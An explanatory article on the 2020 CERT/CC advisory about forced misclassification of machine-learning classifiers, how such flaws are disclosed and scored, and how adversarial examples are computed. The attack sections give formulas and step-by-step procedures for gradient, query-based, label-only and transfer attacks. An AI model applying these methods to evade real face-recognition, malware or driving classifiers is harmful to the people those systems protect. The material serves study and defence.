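# Forced misclassification in machine-learning classifiers and how such flaws are disclosed, scored and fixed

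## The 2020 advisory and the terms needed to read it

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. For example, a mail filter sorts messages into "spam" and "not spam", and a face-recognition system matches a photograph to one of the people it has on file. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, because nobody knows how to write rules for tasks such as recognising a face. They also share a defect that often lets an attacker get a particular wrong answer by altering the input, sometimes so slightly that a person would not notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the result an arbitrary or targeted misclassification, meaning that the attacker chooses which wrong label the program returns.

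On 19 March 2020 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published this finding as a security advisory, Vulnerability Note VU#425163. The centre belongs to Carnegie Mellon University, and much of its work is passing reports of software flaws from the people who find them to the companies that can fix them. Allen Householder, Jonathan Spring, Nathan VanHoudnos and Oren Wright wrote the note, titled "Machine learning classifiers trained via gradient descent are vulnerable to arbitrary misclassification attack". They last updated it on 4 June 2020, at revision 25.

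Researchers already knew all of this. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), a workshop paper that shares three authors with the note, cites a survey that traces published attacks on machine learning back to 2004. The note was unusual because it concerns an algorithm rather than a product, the usual subject of CERT/CC's numbered notes. Spring and colleagues think the last comparable case was probably in 2008, after researchers had found practical attacks on MD5, a cryptographic algorithm for making short fingerprints of files.

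### What the note claims

CERT/CC makes the broad claim that an attacker who can influence the items a model classifies, and who has some information about the training data, the model or its results, can with enough effort make the model return any result the attacker wants. In the cases CERT/CC knew of, this took from seconds to weeks of computing on ordinary hardware. More access generally reduces the effort. CERT/CC attributes the flaw to the training method, gradient descent, but that explanation is doubtful. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) lists decision trees and nearest-neighbour models among those that attackers have fooled, and engineers ordinarily build both without gradient descent.

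Attacks on speech recognition, face recognition and cars illustrate the possible harm. An attacker who can choose the audio clip can make a speech recogniser transcribe it as any text. An attacker can also make a face-recognition system report a chosen identity by using physical eyeglass frames or manipulating the source photo, and this works across many photographs and in different lighting. In March 2019, researchers showed on a closed road course that stickers on the road surface could make a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes. In January 2020, researchers demonstrated similar attacks with projected images, which a drone could cast.

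CERT/CC said in the note that it knew of no specific practical solution, but it made two general recommendations. The first was adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data, along with testing against known attacks using public software libraries such as Cleverhans and Foolbox. The second was defence in depth, which means surrounding the model with protections that do not depend on the model being right. CERT/CC also warned against two popular defences, cleaning up the input before classification and hiding the information that attackers use to compute their changes, neither of which works against an attacker who knows about it.

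Much of the advisory's standard form is blank. CERT/CC notified and listed no vendors because the note describes no particular product. The severity score is 0 with every component empty, which means nobody had scored the flaw.

### How gradient descent trains a classifier

The classifiers in the note are neural networks, which are long formulas with many adjustable numbers, often millions, called parameters. For each input, the formula produces a score for every label, and the program outputs the label with the highest score. Training means finding parameter values that give high scores to the known correct labels of example inputs.

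To do this, a computer needs a measure of how wrong the model is, called the loss. CERT/CC mentions a common one, cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as it approaches 0.

A toy mail filter shows the procedure. It uses one feature, x, the number of links in a message, and one parameter, θ. Its score for "spam" is θ × x, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability. Suppose θ is currently −0.5 and the next training example is a spam message with two links. The score is −1 and the probability of spam is 0.27, so the filter wrongly lets the message through. The loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31.

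The gradient is the slope of the loss, the rate at which it changes as θ changes. For this formula the slope is the model's probability minus the correct one, times x: (0.27 − 1) × 2, which is about −1.46. The minus sign means that raising θ will lower the loss. Gradient descent therefore moves θ a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.1,

new θ = −0.5 − 0.1 × (−1.46) = −0.354.

At this value the filter gives the message a 0.33 probability of being spam and the loss has dropped to about 1.11, but the filter still labels the message incorrectly. Training repeats the step over many examples, usually going through the whole collection several times. In a real network, each step adjusts all the parameters together. "Stochastic" in the note's formal definition means that each step uses one example or a small random batch rather than the entire collection.

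### The formal definition

CERT/CC first describes what training aims at:

θ⋆ = min over θ of E [ L( f(θ, x), y ) ]

The formula means choosing the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible. (Strictly, "min" denotes the smallest loss itself, but here it plainly refers to the parameters that achieve it.) Finding the best parameters for a neural network is often computationally infeasible, so engineers settle for a good-enough set, θ̂. The definition then describes what an attacker can do to a model that uses those parameters.

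| Symbol | Meaning | In the toy filter |
|---|---|---|
| x | the input, as a list of numbers | 2 links |
| y | its label | spam |
| θ | the parameters | −0.5, then −0.354 |
| f(θ, x) | the model's output for x | 0.27, then 0.33 |
| L | the loss | 1.31, then 1.11 |
| E | the average over inputs and labels | average over all mail |
| θ⋆ | the best possible parameters | the θ with the lowest average loss |
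| θ̂ | the parameters that training actually finds | θ when training stops |
| x′ | the altered input | the message as a spammer rewrites it |
| y′ | the wrong label the attacker wants | not spam |
| ε | the limit on the difference between x and x′ | say, one link more or fewer |

The claim is that if stochastic gradient descent produced θ̂, one can find an x′ that differs from x by less than ε but receives an arbitrarily different label y′. The attack changes the input while the parameters stay fixed, whereas training adjusts the parameters to fit a fixed set of examples. Because E is an average, a low loss over ordinary mail doesn't guarantee that the classifier will catch a message a spammer has built to get through.

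CERT/CC's definition calls ε "arbitrary", but ε is best read as a perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker is assumed to be allowed. It cannot mean that any change suffices, however tiny, because if a network's scores vary smoothly with the input and one label is clearly ahead, a small enough change leaves it ahead. The interesting question is how small a budget still lets the attack succeed. The definition also leaves open how to measure the difference between x and x′. For a picture, one could count the altered pixels or take the largest change to any single pixel, and the same attack may fit within one budget but exceed the other.

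The examples are looser than the definition, since anybody can see changes such as eyeglass frames and road stickers. Spring and colleagues acknowledge that researchers favour small budgets because the mathematics is tractable, while a real attacker who can write to a file can change all of it. A budget makes sense in practice where something outside the model, such as a human guard, would catch a larger change.

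### The vocabulary of vulnerability handling

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. It can result from software defects, design decisions, configuration choices, unexpected interactions between systems or changes in the environment. The definition does not require a mistake in the code, which is part of why CERT/CC could apply it to a training method.

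A bug in libpng, the reference library that other programs use to open and save PNG images, illustrates the remaining terms. A PNG file can store each colour value in 8 or 16 bits, and an interlaced file stores the picture in several passes so that a rough version can appear early. When a program asked for 8-bit output from an interlaced 16-bit file, it reserved enough memory for the 8-bit result, but libpng wrote the wider 16-bit data into it. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the program might reserve 4,096 bytes and receive 6,144, and the extra 2,048 bytes would overwrite whatever came next in memory. Every user of an image viewer relies on pictures not overwriting the viewer's memory, even though no viewer comes with a written rule against it. This unwritten rule is an implicit security policy, and the bug let an attacker violate it with a crafted file.

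*libpng 1.6.51*, the maintainer's public announcement (Truta, 2025), credits the discovery to a finder using the name yosiimich and the analysis to Fabio Gritti and John Bowler. On 13 November 2025 the code-hosting company GitHub reserved the identifier CVE-2025-65018 for the bug. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program describes a CVE ID as a unique identifier that lets different parties know they are discussing the same vulnerability. GitHub could assign one because it is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that the CVE Program authorises to issue these identifiers and publish their records. Spring and colleagues put the number of CNAs in 2020 at about 120.

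The first fix blocked every conversion from 16 bits to 8, even for harmless pictures. The second removed that block and gave interlaced files their own intermediate buffer. On 22 November Truta announced version 1.6.51, which contained both changes, and told users to upgrade immediately.

Two days later GitHub published the official entry, the CVE Program's *LIBPNG is vulnerable to a heap buffer overflow in `png_combine_row`* (2025). It lists versions 1.6.0 up to but not including 1.6.51 as affected, and it files the bug under two headings of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), out-of-bounds write and heap-based buffer overflow. The heap is memory that a program claims while it runs. A weakness is a general type of flaw, such as the buffer overflows that thousands of programs have had, while the CVE ID identifies this particular bug in the affected versions of libpng.

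The record also includes a score of 7.1 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates technical severity. The score is high because an attacker needs no account on the victim's machine and can corrupt data or crash the program. It is not higher partly because someone has to open the file.

Most people get libpng inside other software, so the maintainer's release did not by itself fix their copies. *CVE-2025-65018*, a page in the Debian operating system's security tracker, lists two advisories for Debian users. Deployment is the final step, in which the people who run a system install the repair.

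Upgrading to 1.6.51 was a fix, because it removed the vulnerable code. As an emergency measure, a programmer who could not upgrade could request 16-bit output for interlaced 16-bit files, which avoided the overflow. This mitigation left the faulty code in place. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-22695*, the fix introduced a new flaw that made libpng read beyond the end of a buffer, and the maintainers corrected it in version 1.6.54.

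Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means reporting a flaw to those who can fix it and agreeing with them when to publish. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides the work into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. The purpose is to limit the advantage attackers gain while a flaw is public or partly public and systems remain unrepaired. A coordinator such as CERT/CC joins when, for example, the vendor does not respond or the flaw affects many vendors' products.

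### What the ordinary path takes for granted

Reports of the libpng bug could go to the project, where a named maintainer could decide what to do about them. Gradient descent has no maintainer. Spring and colleagues date the basic method for training neural networks to the late 1980s and find no standards body that maintains it. CERT/CC also could not have written to every company that relies on it, because there is no list of which products use which algorithms. Reporting is easier when the flaw is in one company's trained model, since that company can at least receive the report.

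Version numbers also help identify vulnerable software. A scanning tool can read "libpng 1.6.50" on a server, look it up and raise an alert. A trained model can have a version too. Spring and colleagues use the term "model object" for a particular trained model, and they point to some that had been public for years. Others exist only briefly during development. The larger obstacle to tracking models this way is that vendors rarely reveal which model is inside a product, and the organisations that run these systems often do not list models among their assets.

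A classifier's wrong answer comes from its parameters acting together while every line of the program runs as its programmers intended, so there is no faulty line to correct. Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers did not know which lines to change, or which other algorithm to use. Libpng's developers, by contrast, could point to the place where 16-bit data went into an 8-bit buffer. The software around a model also contains plenty of ordinary code like libpng's, and a similar overflow in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, received a CVE ID like any other.

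A classifier has no single faulty line of code to change, so patching it is different from patching ordinary software. A libpng user can check a fix by opening the crafted file in the repaired version and seeing that it no longer causes a crash. Retraining a classifier on adversarial examples makes it harder to fool, but CERT/CC warns that this is no guarantee. According to Spring and colleagues, on the evidence available in 2020, every trained model was still vulnerable to an attacker who knew how it was defended, so a CVE ID for any of them would have stayed open indefinitely.

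## How an input with a chosen wrong label is computed

Training a classifier and attacking one both use the gradient of the loss. Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters to adjust them. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input, using the input gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each part of the input changed slightly.

In the half-trained mail filter from the previous section, θ was −0.5 and the message had two links. The slope of the loss with respect to θ was (0.27 − 1) × x, or −1.46, while the slope with respect to x, the number of links, is (0.27 − 1) × θ, or about +0.37. The second slope is positive, so adding a link raises the loss. A third link lowers the probability of spam from 0.27 to 0.18, so this spammer should add links. Against a better-trained filter, with a positive θ, the spammer should remove them. For a neural network,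 a procedure called backpropagation computes the slopes for all the parameters during training, and it can produce the input gradient with about the same amount of computation.

To get a particular wrong label, an attacker treats that label as correct and changes the input to lower the classifier's loss for it. Training lowers the loss in the same way, but by changing the model's weights. An attacker who will accept any wrong label instead changes the input to raise the loss for the correct one. The two methods are equivalent when there are only two labels, but with a thousand, a particular wrong label is usually harder to get than just any wrong label.

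### Why many small changes add up

An attacker has more to work with in a picture, which has thousands of inputs, than in a single input such as a count of links. Suppose a classifier reads 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02 and adds up the products to get a score. One picture scores +4, which gives the correct label a probability of 98%. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

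The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one, each by the full 8/255. Each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 8/255, or about 0.00063, so all 10,000 changes together lower it by about 6.3, to about −2.3. At that score, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of only 9%.

Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by the same 8/255. Most of the changes cancel, so the total typically moves by 0.00063 × √10,000, or about 0.06. The score stays close to 4, and the classifier's confidence barely changes.

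This example follows *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which gives the largest shift in the score as ε × m × n, where ε is the most any one pixel can change, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. The paper also reports a test on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier made errors on 1.6% of the ordinary digits and 99% of those altered with ε at 0.25.

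Computed changes also cause more errors than random noise in neural networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Computed changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

### How to measure the size of a change

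Researchers commonly state the budget ε in one of three measures:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single input.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L0 is the number of inputs, or for colour pictures usually the number of pixels, that changed at all.

In the linear example, L∞ is 8/255, or 0.031, L2 is 0.031 × √10,000, or 3.1, and L0 is 10,000. If the attacker instead turned one black pixel white, all three would be 1. The single-pixel change is much larger than the faint change to the whole picture when measured by L∞, but smaller when measured by L2 or L0. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use all three and note that none matches human perception perfectly. Some papers measure brightness from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255, so 0.031 and 8 can describe the same size of change.

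### The first gradient-based attacks

Han and Rubinstein credit Battista Biggio's group with first using gradient descent to produce adversarial examples. The group's paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), dates from 2013, but the online copy is later. Its main target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting certain keywords in them. The attacker could only add keywords, because adding an object to a PDF is easy but removing one tends to break the file. The attacker repeatedly computed the slope of the detector's score with respect to each count and took a step that made the file look more harmless, pulling the file back to the allowed distance whenever it strayed too far from the original.

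The detectors were set to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files. Adding 5 to 10 keywords to a malicious file was almost always enough to get it past a linear detector.

Later in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues attacked image classifiers with many labels and chose the label they wanted. They looked for the smallest change r that would give the picture x the label l. A label switches abruptly, so there is no slope to follow, and they therefore minimised a smooth substitute:

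c · |r| + L(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The first term keeps the change small and the second pulls the classifier towards l. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and the researchers searched for a value at which the label changed. They solved the problem with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm. In their best-known demonstration, AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 per pixel, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

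### One step and many steps

L-BFGS was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a method that needs only one gradient, which they called the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the input gradient, one slope for each pixel. The sign function throws away the sizes of the slopes and keeps only plus or minus. The attacker computes the gradient once and then moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. For a chosen label t the formula becomes

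x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)).

In the linear example, this produces exactly the changes described above, and no other change within the budget does more damage. A neural network is not linear, so the slopes at x may be wrong a short distance away, and the single step is only a guess. That guess was often good enough in 2014, when one network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits with ε at 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues also got GoogLeNet, a much larger image classifier, to change its label for a photograph with a budget equal to the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit picture.

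The obvious improvement is to take smaller steps and recompute the slopes after each one. In projected gradient descent,

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵏ, y)) ),

where k counts the steps, α is the size of a step and Π brings the result back within the budget. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the input gradient there and move every pixel by α.
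3. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid range, set it to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. Then start again from other random points and keep the best result.

For a chosen label the attacker again replaces y with t and the plus sign with a minus.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made this the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, they took 7 or 20 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. For a handful of pictures they restarted the search 100,000 times, and the searches ended in many different places but at very similar losses. They conjectured from this that an attacker who relies only on gradients won't do much better. The conjecture remains unproven, and they acknowledged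 that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

The extra steps are useful when an attack must produce a chosen label. Carlini and Wagner tested several attacks against the Inception v3 classifier, using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 labels. They measured change by L∞ and counted an attack as successful regardless of how large a change it needed.

| Attack (2016 test) | Any wrong label | Randomly chosen label | Hardest label to reach |
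|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| The same in many small steps | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The one-step attack always produced a mistake and almost never the desired one. A bigger budget wouldn't have helped it, since the test already allowed any size. ("Hardest" is an approximation, because they tried 100 of the possible labels.)

### The smallest change that works

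Projected gradient descent fixes the budget and asks whether the attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner fix the label and ask how small the change can be, as Szegedy and colleagues had done. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

δ is the change to the picture, ‖δ‖ is its L2 size, and Zᵢ is the network's score for label i before it turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the scores are 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "ostrich", and the attacker wants "ostrich". The best rival leads by 4, so f is 4. As the score for "ostrich" catches up, f falls, and it reaches 0 when the two are level. If κ is 0, f can't fall any further and the search spends its remaining effort on shrinking δ. If κ is 10, the search keeps going until "ostrich" leads by 10, which costs a larger change but gives a more confident mistake.

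Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that works, because the search leaves the picture unchanged if c is too small and does not limit the size of the change if c is too large. In their tests, they used 20 rounds of binary search to choose c, with 10,000 optimisation steps for each value.

Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them can interfere with the optimiser, so the attack writes each altered pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and varies w. This expression always lies in the allowed range. An image file stores brightness in whole steps, and rounding to those steps can undo very small changes. When that happens, the attack adjusts single pixels until the wrong label comes back.

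On ImageNet, the average L2 change was 0.32 when any wrong label would do, 0.96 for a randomly chosen wrong label and 2.22 for the hardest one. A change of 0.96, spread evenly over the 268,203 colour values in one of these pictures, alters each value by about half a brightness step. Each attack took at most a few minutes per picture on 2016 hardware, which is near the fast end of the range of seconds to weeks given in CERT/CC's advisory.

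### What an attacker can do with less access

All of these methods need full access to the model, because backpropagation requires its parameters. A company that offers its classifier over the internet usually keeps the parameters private, so outsiders can only send inputs and see outputs. The difficulty of finding an input that gets the chosen wrong label then depends heavily on what the outputs contain.

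Some services return a score or probability for each label. An attacker can then estimate the gradient by slightly changing one number in the input at a time and measuring how much the score moves. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a single gradient would take more than 150,000 queries. Practical attacks therefore use fewer queries. Some estimate the gradient from a limited number of them, and others try a random change and keep it if the correct label's score falls.

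In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) found that attacks of the second kind waste queries when the attacker would accept any wrong label. The search lowers the correct label's score but drifts between several wrong labels. They instead pick the wrong label with the highest score early in the run and aim for that one. In 4,500 runs on five ImageNet classifiers, this raised the success rate by up to 27 percentage points, though it made no difference to Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients. Choosing a label can therefore let an attack succeed with fewer queries, provided the attacker is free to choose the easiest one.

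Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, cover about 1–2% of the picture with small rectangles, adding and adjusting them one at a time according to the classifier's scores. They report high success with few queries, and less computing time than comparable attacks. The rectangles would exceed any small L∞ budget, but they leave nearly all of the picture unchanged.

Many products return only the winning label, so an attacker can't tell whether most small changes to a picture helped. Attacks usually get around this by working at the boundary where the label flips. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts with a reference picture that already gets the desired label. For each pixel, it records only whether the reference is brighter or darker than the picture the attacker wants to disguise, which gives a direction made up of pluses and minuses. It then tests one point along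 that direction. If the classifier returns the desired label, the method uses repeated halving to find the shortest distance at which it still does. If not, the method rotates, crops, recolours or adds noise to the reference and tries again.

Once the attacker has a direction that works, they flip the signs of whole blocks of pixels and keep each flip that shortens the distance. The attack succeeds when the distance is no more than ε. The distance replaces the missing score because the attacker can measure it from labels alone and gradually reduce it.

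Yuan and colleagues compared their method with older ones on 1,000 pictures from each collection, with a randomly chosen label and a limit of 5,000 queries:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 | ImageNet, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 8.0% | 6.1% |
| RayS | 38.9% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 51.8% | 35.5% |
| Bounce | 69.5% | 29.0% |
| GuidedRay, one reference picture | 81.0% | 40.2% |
| GuidedRay, several reference pictures | 91.1% (with 10) | 77.4% (with 30) |

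The change allowed on ImageNet, 0.2, is 51 brightness steps out of 255. That is over six times the limit in the linear example, and many people would notice it. Even so, most of the attacks with one reference picture failed. Those that succeeded took a median of about 645 queries on ImageNet and 1,300 on CIFAR-10. Against CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on adversarial examples, the success rate was only 5.7%. CERT/CC's claim that an attacker can get any result with sufficient effort is well supported for undefended image classifiers when the attacker has full access. The evidence is much weaker when the attacker sees only labels, can make only small changes and needs a chosen label.

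**Transfer.** An attacker can also avoid most of the queries by having the real classifier label some inputs, training a substitute model on them, and attacking the substitute with full access. The resulting inputs often fool the real classifier too. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute on only 100 files, a fifth of the number used to train the real PDF detector, and evaded the detector nearly as often as with full access to it. Han and Rubinstein cite a later attack by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues in which over 80% of the inputs made on a substitute fooled the real classifier.

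Adversarial examples transferred between networks far less often in other experiments. Szegedy and colleagues made examples that fooled one small network every time, but a slightly larger network of the same type mislabelled only 6.6% of them. The smaller network mislabelled 20.3% of the examples made for the larger one. Random noise caused no errors in either network, even when it was larger than the computed changes.

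How well an attack transfers depends heavily on the substitute model used to compute it. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to resist attack, and it labelled 87.3% of ordinary pictures correctly. A seven-step attack with full access to the classifier cut this to 50.0%. The same attack cut it to 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when computed on a copy trained only on ordinary pictures. These transfer figures count any wrong label, so they give little indication of how often a chosen one carries over.

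An input that fools the substitute model is more likely to fool the target too if the substitute misclassifies it with high confidence. The boundary between two labels lies in a slightly different place in each model, so an input that has only just crossed it in the substitute may not have crossed it in the target. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that Carlini and Wagner found more transfer as they increased the confidence parameter κ.

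*Latent Danger Zone* (2025) makes the strongest recent claim, reporting that its method reached a chosen label on the ImageNet classifier DenseNet-169 in 93.71% of attempts, with an average of 2.12 queries. An attacker can't learn much about a model from two queries, so nearly all of the useful information must come from preparation elsewhere, which makes the method closer to transfer than to a search. On DeiT-Base, a classifier with a different internal design, the same method reached 64.05% with about 60 queries, so both its success rate and its query count depend on the model attacked.

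### How a failed attack can look like a robust model

Anyone with the classifier can verify a successful attack by entering the altered input and reading the label. A failed attack doesn't prove that no such input exists, because the search may have missed it. Carlini and Wagner therefore treat attacks as giving an upper bound on robustness, and only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound. A classifier with 60% accuracy under one attack could have any accuracy up to 60% under a better one.

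In 2013, Biggio and colleagues found that neural networks seemed "much more robust" than their other PDF detectors. They traced the difference to flat regions, where the slope of the network's score is close to zero, so the search stopped after a few steps for most files. When they added a second term to the search's objective that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, the search could continue through these regions and evaded the networks much more often.

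A defence called defensive distillation later produced the same illusion through rounding. Developers train one network, then train a second on the probabilities that the first produces, dividing the scores by a constant such as 100 during training. They drop the division when the second network is in use, which makes its scores about 100 times larger than normal. In the linear example, a score of 4 would become 400. The probability of the correct label would then differ from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which is far too little for a standard 32-bit number to represent, so the computer would round the probability to exactly 1. The slope for each pixel contains the factor (probability − 1), so every slope would be 0 and the attack would never change the original picture.

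In the original tests, this defence cut the attack success rate from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack works on the scores and avoids the rounding, and it succeeded every time on the distilled networks they trained. Dividing the scores by 100 again was enough to make the older L-BFGS attack work. The fast gradient sign method still failed after this change, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

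A usable gradient can also lead an attack the wrong way. Han and Rubinstein trained two versions of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, on the same toy data, and both labelled every test point correctly. Following the gradient moved two chosen points across the boundary in one version. In the other, the same points moved away from the boundary or needed many more steps to cross it, because the attack made them less like their own class without making them more like the other. When there are more than two classes, Han and Rubinstein suggest following the ratio of the scores for the input's own class and the chosen wrong class, so that lowering both together no longer counts as progress.

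The choice of the formula f can decide whether the attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f against one handwriting classifier, with the same optimiser and randomly chosen labels. When they used the tanh method to keep pixels in range, the success rate ranged from 44% to 100%, depending on the version.

A tester who stops an attack too soon can overestimate a classifier's robustness. With the same model and limit on perturbation size, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier had a robust accuracy of 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% under twenty. Query limits have a similar effect. GuidedRay's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 14.4% after 500 queries and 81.0% after 5,000. The choice of attack can matter even more. On the ImageNet classifier, RayS, which was designed to produce any wrong label, failed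 in all 1,000 attempts to produce a chosen one, while GuidedRay succeeded on 402.

A failed attack can sometimes be detected without a better one, because a large enough budget must defeat any classifier. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than half of the brightness range can turn every picture the same grey. Mądry and colleagues used this to question a result from Uri Shaham, Yutaro Yamada and Sahand Negahban, who had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. No classifier can reach that accuracy at that budget against a competent attacker. Shaham and colleagues had tested only with the fast gradient sign method, which had missed changes as simple as turning the picture grey.

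## Why such inputs exist, and whether gradient descent is the cause

The libpng maintainers could fix their overflow because they knew what caused it. CERT/CC attributes misclassification to the use of gradient descent. If that is correct, developers need another way to train classifiers. If the cause is instead the data, or the goal that developers set for training, changing the training method would not fix the flaw. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), there is still no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

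### Explanations that do not blame the training method

According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that neural networks behave almost linearly, so tiny changes to thousands of inputs add up, as in the 10,000-pixel example. This early explanation is behind the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that assumes linearity. The attack's success is evidence for the explanation.

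Linearity makes a classifier fragile only if the boundary between two labels also runs close to ordinary pictures. The attack in that example took 6.3 off a score of 4. If ordinary pictures had scored 40, the same attack on the same weights would have failed. Linearity doesn't explain why the boundary is so close. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin, whose 2016 objections *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* summarises, argue that the boundary is tilted, so that it passes close to the data in directions in which the data hardly vary. Because ordinary pictures differ so little in those directions, the tilt does little harm to ordinary accuracy.

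Other researchers suggest that classifiers are reliable on realistic inputs but easily fooled by unrealistic ones, because their training data contained none. This can't be the full explanation, since David Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples among realistic inputs too.

High-dimensional geometry is one reason such inputs exist, and it applies to every classifier, however it was trained. Suppose each input consists of 10,000 numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier mislabels 1% of such inputs. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all inputs lie within an L2 distance of 2.33 of a mislabelled one, while a typical input has an L2 length of about 100. Cutting the error rate to one in a million raises that distance only to 4.75.

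Justin Gilmer and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2018 with points on two concentric spheres. Networks that correctly classified millions of random points still misclassified points very close to typical ones. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) cites work by Ali Shafahi and colleagues among the proofs that some kinds of data allow no robust classifier.

These limits depend on how the data are spread. Min and Vidal also cite a 2023 result that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in a small part of the space of possible inputs. Photographs may well meet this condition, since random pixel values almost never look like a photograph. The proofs therefore don't show that a robust image classifier is impossible.

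Even untrained networks can have adversarial examples. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, list several proofs of this for networks with random parameters, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers convolutional networks, a type often used for images. Training usually starts from random parameters, so a network can have adversarial examples before gradient descent begins. But Vardi and colleagues point out that trained networks are no longer random, so these results may not apply to them.

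The data may also contain patterns that predict the label well but are easy to alter. *Ignition Phase* (2025) credits Andrew Ilyas and colleagues with the argument that classifiers rely on such "non-robust features", which people often cannot see or make sense of. In a 2019 experiment, they altered training pictures until a network mislabelled them, then recorded the wrong labels as correct, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled a cat. A second network trained only on these pictures labelled ordinary ones correctly far more often than chance. The faint changes apparently contained patterns that also help identify real cats.

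Researchers disputed how much this proves in replies published the same year in the journal *Distill*. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from another network's mistakes on unaltered pictures, so the second network's success may come partly from knowledge passed on through the first one's labels. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but taught a second almost nothing about real pictures, so at least some adversarial examples are plain errors.

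If fragile features do account for most of the problem, gradient descent is working as intended. Its users want a low average loss, and every predictive pattern helps lower it, including patterns that an attacker can easily change. A different method that lowered the loss equally well would probably use those patterns too.

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proposed in 2018 that classifiers have too few training examples. For a simple problem with two classes, they proved that a single example can be enough for high ordinary accuracy, while high robust accuracy requires a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of values in each input. Images with a hundred times as many pixels would require about ten times as many examples.

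A more recent explanation concerns how networks store information. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, study networks that represent more concepts than they have dimensions. The concepts have to overlap, so a change aimed at one also disturbs others. For example, two concepts at right angles on a circle of radius 1 are each 0.71 from the boundary between them. If eight concepts are spaced evenly around the circle, each is only 0.38 from the nearest boundary. In synthetic settings where they controlled the overlap, they found that it was enough to make a network vulnerable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) makes a stronger claim, as its title suggests. The synthetic results show that overlap is one possible cause, but not how much it contributes in a large image classifier.

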